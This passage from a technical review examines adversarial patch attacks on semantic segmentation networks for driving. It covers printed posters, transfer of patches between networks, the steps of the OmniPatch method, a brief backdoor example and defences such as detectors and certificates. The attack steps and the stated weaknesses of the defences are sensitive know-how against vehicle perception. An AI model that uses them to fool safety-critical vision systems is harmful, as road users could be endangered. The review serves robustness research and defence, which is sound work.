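Both papers report that the scene-specific attack generally beats EOT. With one patch, it gave a lower mIoU than EOT in only four of the nine cases, tied in four and did worse in one. With two patches, it gave a lower mIoU in all nine, but two patches also had twice the total area of one.

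The ranking of the networks also changed, with DDRNet losing least on Cityscapes but most in CARLA. Its mIoU in CARLA was on average 0.08 lower with the scene-specific patch than with random noise, compared with 0.06 lower for BiSeNet and 0.03 for ICNet. Fine-tuning and the choice of scenes may have mattered more than the context module.

### A poster in a real street

For the street test, Nesti and colleagues collected 1,000 images with a dashboard camera. They used EOT to optimise a patch for ICNet, with the network's own predictions as labels, and printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster.

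The poster changed the labels across a considerable area, unlike a printed random pattern, but distant areas kept their labels. The images had not been labelled by hand, so Rossolini and colleagues could not compute mIoU. Instead, they painted the poster white in each frame and counted how many labels outside it changed. Fewer than 15% changed in the earlier frames, and the effect grew as the car came closer.

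*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) wrongly states that the poster could hide the target object. The attack was untargeted, so there was no target object. Nesti and colleagues conclude from their results that the practical relevance of such attacks is questionable. They are more cautious in their supplement, where they note that they chose a small poster to save money and that legal billboards can be much larger.

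### Other printed tests

Few other studies have tested printed patches on segmentation networks. Kontár and Horváth (2022), in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, printed a patch that made a small U-Net label a cylinder as a cube. The patch was attached to the cylinder, so this was a direct attack.

A printed pattern can affect other parts of a scene if the attacker has tampered with the training data so that the network learns to respond to it. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (2023), a printed trigger on a tree changed the labels of a parked car in a backdoored DeepLabv3. Printing and photographing a pattern therefore doesn't necessarily remove its remote effect, though the published example is a single scene.

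*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) appears to contain the only test of printed attacks on segmentation from 2025 or 2026. They put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above. No attack succeeded, and they conclude that the true success rate is at most 13.3%, which corresponds to 21 failures in 21 trials at 95% confidence. Their simulated success rate was 12.1%, and at that rate all 21 trials would still fail about 7% of the time, so the test is too small to show whether printing weakened the attack. The decals were again placed on the vehicles whose labels they were meant to change.

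Printed attacks on object detectors have been more successful. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), detectors missed a pedestrian wearing a patch printed on A4 paper as a car approached. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports high success rates in real scenes. In aerial detection, however, Shrestha and colleagues report that *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found a large gap between digital and physical results. A detector makes one decision per object, so none of these tests shows whether a printed patch can change a segmentation network's labels throughout a street scene.

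### Why the effect shrinks

According to *AdvScene* (2026), a patch has to survive printing, camera capture, sensor noise, and changes in viewpoint, distance and lighting. The studies above tested some of these factors, but rarely one at a time.

An object of width L at distance d appears fL/d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a camera with a 90° field of view and images 2,048 pixels wide, f is 1,024. At 20 metres, facing the camera, CARLA's billboard would measure 384 × 192 pixels and cover 3.5% of the image, while the printed poster would measure about 102 × 51 pixels and cover 0.25%. The poster would have to be about 7 metres away to match the smallest digital patch in size.

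The dashboard camera may have had a different focal length, but at any given distance the billboard would cover 14 times as much of the image as the poster. Nesti and colleagues confirmed in CARLA that larger billboards did more damage to ICNet in all three scenes. In the street test, the poster's angle and background changed along with its apparent size as the car approached, so the test can't isolate the effect of size.

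The researchers varied brightness and contrast by 10% when training the CARLA patches, but used only one weather setting. They could not control the weather in the street. Neither study measured how much accuracy depends on lighting alone.

Nesti and colleagues had a loss term for colours that a printer can't reproduce, but they set its weight to zero because they found it unnecessary. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were 46% less saturated on average. Yet when they limited a patch to printable colours in simulation, it became more effective against three of six segmentation networks. A limited range of colours therefore doesn't necessarily weaken an attack if the attacker plans for it.

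Other physical constraints can weaken the attack. The simulated success rate of a 1.2-metre decal against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1% when Shrestha and colleagues also removed fine detail that a distant camera can't capture and required a plausible design.

**One patch for many views.** Shrestha and colleagues also compared decals fitted to a single image with decals that had to work on many vehicles and views. The table shows the share of vehicle pixels outside the decal that SegFormer-B0 stopped labelling as vehicle, in simulation:

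| Decal | Fitted to one image | Same decal for all images |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of pixels | 47.0% | 6.5% |
| Printable | 26.2% | 3.0% |

Making the decal printable roughly halved its reach, while requiring it to work on all images cut it by a factor of seven to nine. Most of the loss therefore occurred before printing. The training procedures also differed, and the affected pixels were all on the vehicle that carried the decal, so the exact factors may not apply to a street scene.

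The same factor could explain part of the contrast with Nakka and Salzmann's distance test, which used new noise for every image. But it can't explain all of it, because their universal patches still changed labels far away in PSPNet and PSANet. A large printed patch for one of these two networks would be a better test of remote effects than the small poster for ICNet.

### Does the attacker need the exact model?

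An attacker may not know which network a car uses. To see whether that matters, Nesti and colleagues tested each 200 × 400 Cityscapes patch on the other networks as well. The table shows the mIoU:

| Patch trained for | Tested on ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet | PSPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| ICNet | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| BiSeNet | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
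| DDRNet | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| PSPNet | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Patches usually did little damage to networks they weren't made for. PSPNet's mIoU fell by 0.50 with its own patch but by at most 0.06 with the other networks' patches. DDRNet was an exception, since the patches made for ICNet and BiSeNet did three quarters as much damage to it as its own. In the CARLA simulator, a patch made for another network lowered mIoU by at most 0.01 more than random noise did. Shekhar and colleagues also found that their patches hardly transferred between networks.

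Shrestha and colleagues provide a counterexample with simulated decals, which they trained on SegFormer-B0 and a detector but not on DeepLabv3. On average, the printable versions succeeded in 15% of cases against SegFormer-B0 and in 78% against DeepLabv3. An unoptimised decal of the same size succeeded against DeepLabv3 in 17% of cases. How well a direct attack transfers evidently depends heavily on the target network.

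Aggarwal and colleagues designed OmniPatch, the patch for SegFormer and PIDNet-S from the previous section, to work on networks that the attacker can't access:

1. Place the patch on or near a pole, at a point where SegFormer's labels are especially uncertain.
2. Train the patch on SegFormer alone for ten passes. An extra loss term draws attention towards the patch.
3. Train it on both networks for ten more passes, and reward updates that help against both.

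The reward in the last step is the cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients with respect to the patch. It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Without this reward, PIDNet-L's mIoU under attack was 0.787 instead of 0.753.

These are the mIoU values for the four networks that Aggarwal and colleagues did not use in training:

| Network | Random noise | Shekhar and colleagues' patch for PIDNet-S | OmniPatch at the centre | OmniPatch near poles |
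|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.753 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.669 | 0.641 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.604 |

OmniPatch transferred better than the earlier patch even at the centre, so an attacker doesn't always need the exact model. PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L are closely related to a network used in training, so the two BiSeNets, where the losses were smaller, are a harder test of transfer.

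The gain from placing the patch near poles is harder to interpret, because some of the loss may come from the patch covering part of a pole. There are so few pole pixels that this lowers mIoU noticeably. Random noise in the same place would show how much of the loss comes from hiding the pole. But Aggarwal and colleagues probably put their noise at the centre, since their random-noise scores for the PIDNets match those of Shekhar and colleagues, who put it there.

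In OmniPatch's published examples, the errors are centred on the patch in every network, so the paper also doesn't show that a transferable patch has a long reach. Aggarwal and colleagues varied the patch's size, angle and position during training to imitate real conditions, but they have not yet tested a printed version.

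## Can a network keep context and limit the spread?

A network can keep its context and limit the spread of local attacks to some extent. A detector can flag many of these attacks without changing the network's context modules, and a certificate can prove that no patch up to a given size can change certain labels. But the detector that works best on local attacks has not been tested against an attacker who tries to evade it. The proofs cover at most 63% of the pixels on average and take seconds per image.

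Using an ensemble or training on images with erased objects changes how much the labels depend on context. Other defences look for traces of an attack, cover the altered area, restrict which pixels can influence a label, or prove a limit on the damage.

### Comparing overlapping crops

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, check whether the labels stay the same when their surroundings change slightly:

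1. Choose two square crops of the image, each 512 pixels wide, with the second shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction.
2. Run the network on each crop separately.
3. Compute the mIoU between the two label maps in the area where the crops overlap.
4. Repeat this for up to 50 random pairs and average the results.
5. Raise an alarm if the average is lower than on clean images.

Noise that an attacker optimises for the whole image loses much of its effect when the network processes only part of the image. The network then labels the same pixels differently in two overlapping crops.

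The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xiao and colleagues attacked two networks, DRN and DLA, with whole-image noise that made the label map show a cartoon cat or a single colour. On Cityscapes, the detector scored 0.91 to 0.98 with one pair of crops and 1.00 with five or more.

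They also tested an attacker who knows about the crops and optimises the noise for the whole image and a random set of crops at once. With five or more pairs of crops, the AUROC was still 1.00. The defender picks new crops every time, and there are too many possible crops for the attacker to optimise against them all.

A simpler detector, which compares the labels before and after blurring the image, shows why this test matters. It scored at least 0.95 against ordinary attacks, but its score fell to 0 in several cases when the attacker included the blur when computing the attack.

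Fifty pairs require 100 runs of the network. On a full-size Cityscapes image, each crop covers one eighth of the area, so the 100 runs take about 12.5 times as much computation as labelling the image once. Five pairs take about 1.25 times as much.

The crop test fails on local attacks. Nakka and Salzmann tried it with 50 crops, each 256 pixels wide, on their adaptive attacks, which choose the most effective patches for each image. The test's AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.59. They suggest that under a local attack, the agreement between crops is much closer to what it is on a clean image.

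The position of the patch relative to the two crops helps to explain this:

- If both crops contain the patch, the network tends to make the same mistakes in both, so the labels agree.
- If neither crop contains it, the network labels both as it would in a clean image. The labels agree again, although those of the full image are wrong.
- If only one crop contains it, the labels can disagree. With Xiao and colleagues' settings this is uncommon, because the second crop leaves out only 12% to 23% of the first crop's area.

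The low scores could also arise because local attacks change fewer labels, but Nakka and Salzmann's universal patch changed 60% of the labels in PSANet, and the crop test still scored only 0.65. Comparing each crop with the full image instead of another crop might work better, since a crop without the patch would reveal which labels in the full image are wrong. It would also cause false alarms wherever a label legitimately depends on context outside the crop.

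### Measuring how unusual the features are

An indirect attack leaves the colours of the mislabelled pixels unchanged, but it does change the feature vectors inside the network. Nakka and Salzmann's own detector measures how far each vector is from what is typical for its class.

They first use training images to compute the average feature vector $\mu_c^\ell$ for each class c at each layer ℓ, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma^\ell$, which describes how much the features normally vary. For the feature vector $X_j^\ell$ at position j, the score is

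$$C(X_j^\ell)=\max_{c}\;-\big(X_j^\ell-\mu_c^\ell\big)^{\mathsf T}\big(\Sigma^\ell\big)^{-1}\big(X_j^\ell-\mu_c^\ell\big)$$

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. The distance counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the features normally vary little. If one feature has a variance of 4 and another has a variance of 1, a deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance in the first and 2²/1 = 4 in the second.

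A logistic regression, a simple classifier, then combines the scores from all layers to predict whether an attack has changed the label at position j. For a prediction about the whole image, the method sums each layer's scores over all positions and trains another logistic regression on the totals.

Nakka and Salzmann compared this with the crop test and with image re-synthesis, which generates a picture from the predicted labels and compares it with the input. These are the AUROC values for their adaptive attacks on Cityscapes:

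| Network | Crop test | Image re-synthesis | Feature distance | Feature distance, locating mislabelled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| PSPNet | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PSANet | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DANet | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Feature distance also scored best of the three on universal patches, at 0.92 to 1.00, although image re-synthesis matched it on PSANet. Feature distance needs only one run of the network, and it can locate the labels that a driver or a control system should distrust.

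Two entries in the published results look wrong. PSPNet has the same three image-level scores for the adaptive attack as for noise on all static parts of the scene, which suggests a copying error. The adaptive attack on DANet is reported to have changed 43% of all labels, but it targeted only vehicles and people, which cover far less of these images. The detector's advantage over the others is so consistent that neither error would change the ranking.

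A bigger problem is that the attacker in the main experiments doesn't know about the detector, although Nakka and Salzmann call the attack adaptive. An attacker who knew about it could add a term to the objective that keeps the features close to a class average. Ordinary gradient descent could handle this term because the score is easy to differentiate. The attack might then change fewer labels, but the blur detector's fall from nearly 1 to 0 shows that good results against an unaware attacker prove little.

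The logistic regression also learns from examples of attacks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones. Even a low false alarm rate would be a nuisance in a car. At 20 frames per second, a rate of 1% would produce one false alarm every five seconds on average.

### Covering the patch

If a defence can find the patch, it can hide its pixels or remove their features before they reach the context module. Rossolini and colleagues developed such a defence, which looks for unusually large values inside the network and covers the areas that cause them.

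The arithmetic of pooling shows why a patch should produce such values. To shift the average of N cells by Δg, an attacker who controls k of them has to raise each one by

$$\frac{N}{k}\,\Delta g$$

In the earlier example, a patch covering 81 of 8,192 cells had to raise the value in each of those 81 cells by about 50 to shift the average by 0.5. A rise that large is easy to detect if the channel's normal values lie between 0 and 5.

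*LanCe* (2019), a defence for image classifiers, likewise treats patches as meaningless patterns that cause abnormally strong activations. To find out what a neuron normally responds to, it computes an input that maximises the neuron's output. It then checks new inputs for inconsistencies and tries to recover the original data. A classifier needs only enough of the image recovered to give one correct label, while a segmentation network also has to label the area behind the patch.

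Suppose the defence removes every cell with a value above 5. An attacker who stays just below this limit can shift the global average by at most 5 × 81/8,192, or about 0.05. In the earlier example, this would raise the logit for "road" by 0.25 instead of 2.5, so only labels with very narrow margins would change.

The same calculation shows where the protection is weaker:

- In PSPNet's 6 × 6 grid, the patch can make up 36% of one cell's average. Without exceeding the limit, it can still shift that average by about 1.8, so nearby labels remain at risk.
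- Noise spread over half of the image needs a rise of only 1 per cell to shift the global average by 0.5. Every value can stay within the normal range.
- Attention can give a single position half of the total weight. A normal value of 5 then contributes 2.5 to the output, so the defence would also have to look for unusual similarity scores.

An attacker who knows the limit can include it in the optimisation, but the bound on the global average still holds if the defence removes every cell above the limit. A lower limit gives more protection but also removes more real objects that cause strong activations.

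### Restricting the view or changing the pooling

Restricting the receptive field limits the spread. If each label depends only on an area of r × r pixels, a patch of h × w pixels can affect at most (h + r − 1)(w + r − 1) labels, however strong the patch is.

The shortened FCNs from the section on architectures give an idea of the cost. The table applies the formula to a patch of 51 × 102 pixels in the centre of a 512 × 1024 image, and repeats the accuracy that Shelhamer and colleagues measured on Pascal VOC:

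| Receptive field (pixels) | Labels the patch could affect | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 2.6% | 9.2 |
| 100 | 5.8% | 22.4 |
| 212 | 15.6% | 50.0 |
| 404 | 43.7% | 63.6 |

Guaranteeing 94% of the labels would reduce the network's accuracy by about two thirds. This overstates the effect of a small receptive field, because the shortened networks also have fewer layers. A deep network designed for a small receptive field would probably do better.

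Such designs exist for image classification. BagNets classify an image from many small areas and then combine the results. Several defences against patches, including Xiang and colleagues' PatchGuard, build on them because a small patch can influence only a few of these areas. This design helps segmentation less. In a classifier, the results from unaffected areas can outweigh those from affected ones, but a segmentation network must still label each pixel in the affected areas, and the other areas lack the context to help.

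A milder option is to keep a wide receptive field but give distant pixels little influence. The FCN in Nakka and Salzmann's tests works this way, and noise 100 pixels away changed hardly any of its labels. Such a network can resist distant attacks in practice, but its resistance isn't guaranteed.

One could also keep pooling over the whole image but replace the average with a statistic that a few cells can't move far, such as the median. A patch covering 81 of 8,192 cells can shift the median by at most 81 places in the sorted list of values, no matter how extreme the patch's values are. Maximum pooling would have the opposite effect, since a single cell can determine the output.

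Switching from average to maximum pooling lowered PSPNet's mIoU by less than one point, so changing the statistic doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. The segmentation studies discussed here did not test a median. A median ignores anything that occupies less than half of the area, so it might lose much of the useful context.

In some parts of a network, more context improves stability. *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper, 2023) studied the steps that enlarge a coarse feature map to the size of the image. These steps have to restore fine detail that the coarse map lacks, such as sharp edges, and errors here can make labels unstable. The paper found that predictions were stable and accurate when upsampling could draw on a large spatial context.

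This may not contradict the case for a narrower view, because the scale is probably different. On a map 8 times coarser than the image, widening a filter from 3 to 7 positions extends its reach from 8 to 24 pixels on each side, while global pooling connects pixels hundreds of positions apart. A network could therefore use wide upsampling filters without letting an attack on one side of the street directly affect predictions on the other.

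### Proving that no patch can change a label

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a certain kind can change a label. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) introduced demasked smoothing, which provides certificates against patches and works with any segmentation network, including those with global context. The certificates cover any patch that fits in a rectangle of a given size, whatever its content or position.

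The method hides parts of the image, fills them in with an inpainting model, and runs the segmentation network on each result. It can guarantee either that a patch can't change a pixel's label without setting off an alarm at that pixel (certified detection) or that a patch can't change the label at all (certified recovery).

For certified detection, each mask hides one vertical strip, and the strips overlap so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. If the image is 512 pixels wide and the patch 51, strips as wide as the patch would require 462 masks, but nine are enough if the strips are 102 pixels wide. The network labels the full image and each masked version, and a pixel passes the check if it gets the same label in all of them.

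The proof for a pixel that passes the check in the clean image has three steps:

1. One mask hides the patch completely. This masked version is the same with and without the patch, so the pixel's label in it can't change.
2. In the clean image, the pixel passed the check, so that label equals its original label.
3. If the pixel also passes the check in the attacked image, its label in the full image equals the same label. The patch has therefore not changed it.

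The proof here relies on comparing the full image with a version without the patch, a comparison the crop test doesn't make. Inpainting also preserves most of the context, which a small crop removes.

Certified recovery requires much more masking. Each mask reveals only some vertical strips of the image, and every strip is visible in exactly one mask. Since a strip is as wide as the patch, the patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips and affect at most two masked versions. With five masks, at least three versions' votes on each pixel's label are unaffected, so the patch can't overturn the majority if all five versions agree on that label in the clean image. In general, if a patch can affect T versions, the method needs at least 2T + 1 masks.

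With five masks, each version shows only about a fifth of the image, and the inpainting model fills in the rest. A pedestrian who fits inside one strip is visible in only one version, so the correct label will probably lose the vote. The guarantee is therefore likely to cover large areas such as sky and road better than the small objects that matter most in traffic.

Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on the ADE20K validation set with BEiT-B, a transformer. On average, they certified 63% of the pixels for detection against a patch covering 1% of the image, and 46% for recovery against a patch covering 0.5%. On five graphics processors, detection took about 3.6 seconds per image and recovery about 2.2 seconds, which is far too slow for a moving car.

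Certified detection leaves the label map unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images. But pixels that fail the check cause alarms even without an attack, which could affect up to 37% of the image when 63% is certified. An attacker can also set off alarms on purpose, since the certificate rules out only undetected changes. Certified recovery replaces the label map with the result of the vote, and Yatsura and colleagues note that this kind of defence usually lowers accuracy on clean images considerably.

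The guarantee applies to a single patch. Two patches could touch four strips, so recovery would need nine masks, each showing about a ninth of the image. For detection, each mask would have to cover two strips, which raises the number of masks from 9 to as many as 36 in the example above. Rossolini and colleagues' tests with pairs of patches show that two-patch attacks are realistic.

### Certificates that take distance into account

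Demasked smoothing treats all parts of the image alike. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the fact that nearby pixels usually influence a label more than distant ones. Its method certifies labels against changes with a limited norm rather than patches of unlimited strength.

It builds on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and takes the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning label has a probability of q, no change with a Euclidean length below

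$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can replace it. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and q = 0.95, the limit is 0.25 × 1.645, or 0.41, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. More noise raises the limit as long as q stays the same, but it also makes the network less accurate.

Schuchardt and colleagues divide the image into a grid and smooth each cell's labels separately. To label the top right cell, they add little noise there and much more in distant cells. The network thus has a fairly clear view of the area it is labelling but only a noisy view of its context. For each label n, the method obtains a condition of the form

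$$\sum_d w_d^{(n)}\,|x'_d-x_d|^2<\eta^{(n)}$$

Here $x_d$ is an input value, $x'_d$ is the same value after the attack, and $w_d^{(n)}$ is a weight that is smaller where the method added more noise. The label can't change as long as the sum stays below the threshold $\eta^{(n)}$.

Suppose that for labels on the left side of the image, changes on the left have a weight of 1, changes on the right have a weight of 0.1, and the threshold is 1. A change on the left then needs a squared length of at least 1 to affect these labels, while a change on the right needs at least 10. An indirect attack from the right has to be about 3.2 times as long as a direct one from the left. This limit on the spread is guaranteed, and the network can still use some information from the whole image.

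The method also takes into account that the attacker has to change many labels with a single image. Suppose the weights for labels on the right are the mirror image of those on the left, and the attacker's change to the image can have a total squared length of up to 1.5. This might be enough to change the labels on either side alone, so checking the two sides separately guarantees nothing. But changing both would require at least 0.91 on each side, or 1.82 in total, so the labels on at least one side are safe.

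Schuchardt and colleagues find the smallest number of safe labels in a real image by solving an optimisation problem over all ways of dividing the attacker's budget. They report higher accuracy and stronger certificates than with earlier methods. The advantage depends on different labels relying mainly on different parts of the image. A network like PSANet, where distant areas strongly influence a label, would probably lose more accuracy from the heavy noise.

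The computation is also slow. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published implementation used 153,600 noisy copies of one Cityscapes image and took 1,204 seconds (about 20 minutes) to process them.

### Faster certificates for very small changes

Massena and colleagues limit how strongly the network can respond to any change in the image, so they don't need random sampling. Their version of DeepLabv3 has a known Lipschitz constant L, so a change of length ε in the image can change the logits by a total length of at most Lε. They leave out attention because standard attention layers have no such constant.

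If a pixel has a margin of m, the shortest change in the logits that can flip its label lowers the highest logit by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2. Its length is m/√2, so the change in the image must have a length of at least

$$R=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The limit Lε applies to the logits of all pixels together, so every flipped label uses up part of it. An attack can flip at most n labels, where n is the largest number for which the n smallest values of R² add up to no more than ε². For example, if R were 0.001 at every pixel, a change of length 0.17 could flip at most 28,900 labels, which is less than 3% of a 1024 × 1024 image. The network can still pool over the whole image, because the bound does not depend on the distance between pixels.

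On Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues guarantee that 81.80% of the pixels keep a correct label under any change of length up to 0.1, and 77.34% under any change of length up to 0.17. Computing the labels and the certificate takes about 0.1 seconds. SegCertify, an earlier method that adds the same amount of noise everywhere, reached 83.13% and 84.84% but took about a minute per image.

The guarantee is much weaker for small objects. With a length of 0.1, the guaranteed IoU for people falls from 47.37% to 3.83%. This is a pessimistic bound, not the result of an actual attack, but it means the certificate offers pedestrians almost no protection. The Lipschitz constraint also lowers accuracy. When Massena and colleagues trained for the highest accuracy on clean images, the constrained network reached an mIoU of 51.80%, compared with 64.55% for the same design without the constraint. That constrained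 network's labels were still too easy to change for useful certificates, so the certified network is probably even less accurate.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, give a different kind of guarantee. They draw random changes from a chosen distribution, run the network on each altered image, and compute a range for every logit. They count a label as robust if the logit of the original class stays above all others throughout its range.

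With 8,000 samples, they can state with 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of new changes from the same distribution will stay within these ranges. If more than 0.1% of changes fell outside, the expected number among 8,000 samples would be at least eight, and the chance of finding no more than one would be at most 0.3%.

On Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues' method left less than 0.1% of the pixels uncertain, with a guarantee that covered 99% of random changes. SegCertify left 7% to 39% uncertain, depending on the amount of noise and the size of the change. But SegCertify's guarantee covers every change up to a certain length, including the worst one, although it applies only to the smoothed network. Hashemi and colleagues leave the worst case to future work.

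Neither the Lipschitz certificates nor the probabilistic method covers a large change to a small area. For the Lipschitz certificates, the obstacle is the size of the change. The table compares the lengths that Massena and colleagues certified, and those in Hashemi and colleagues' test of SegCertify, with the average lengths in Nakka and Salzmann's detection experiments:

| Change | Euclidean length |
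|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificates | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| SegCertify | 0.17 to 0.82 |
| Noise on all static parts of the scene | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Adaptive local attacks | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Universal patches | 37 to 39 |

The largest change in the Lipschitz tests has a length (L2 norm) of 0.17. The adaptive local attacks are at least 18 times as long, and the universal patches more than 200 times. A change of length 0.17 can visibly alter a single pixel, by about 25 of 255 brightness levels in each colour. Spread evenly over a patch of 51 × 102 pixels, it alters each pixel by a third of one level in each colour.

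The probabilistic method is limited by its reliance on random samples. Some of Hashemi and colleagues' tests make large changes to individual pixels by darkening randomly chosen bright ones. One could also restrict the changes to a small rectangle, but the samples would then be patches of random noise, which do much less damage than optimised patches. A network could therefore have almost every label certified and still fail against a patch computed by an attacker.
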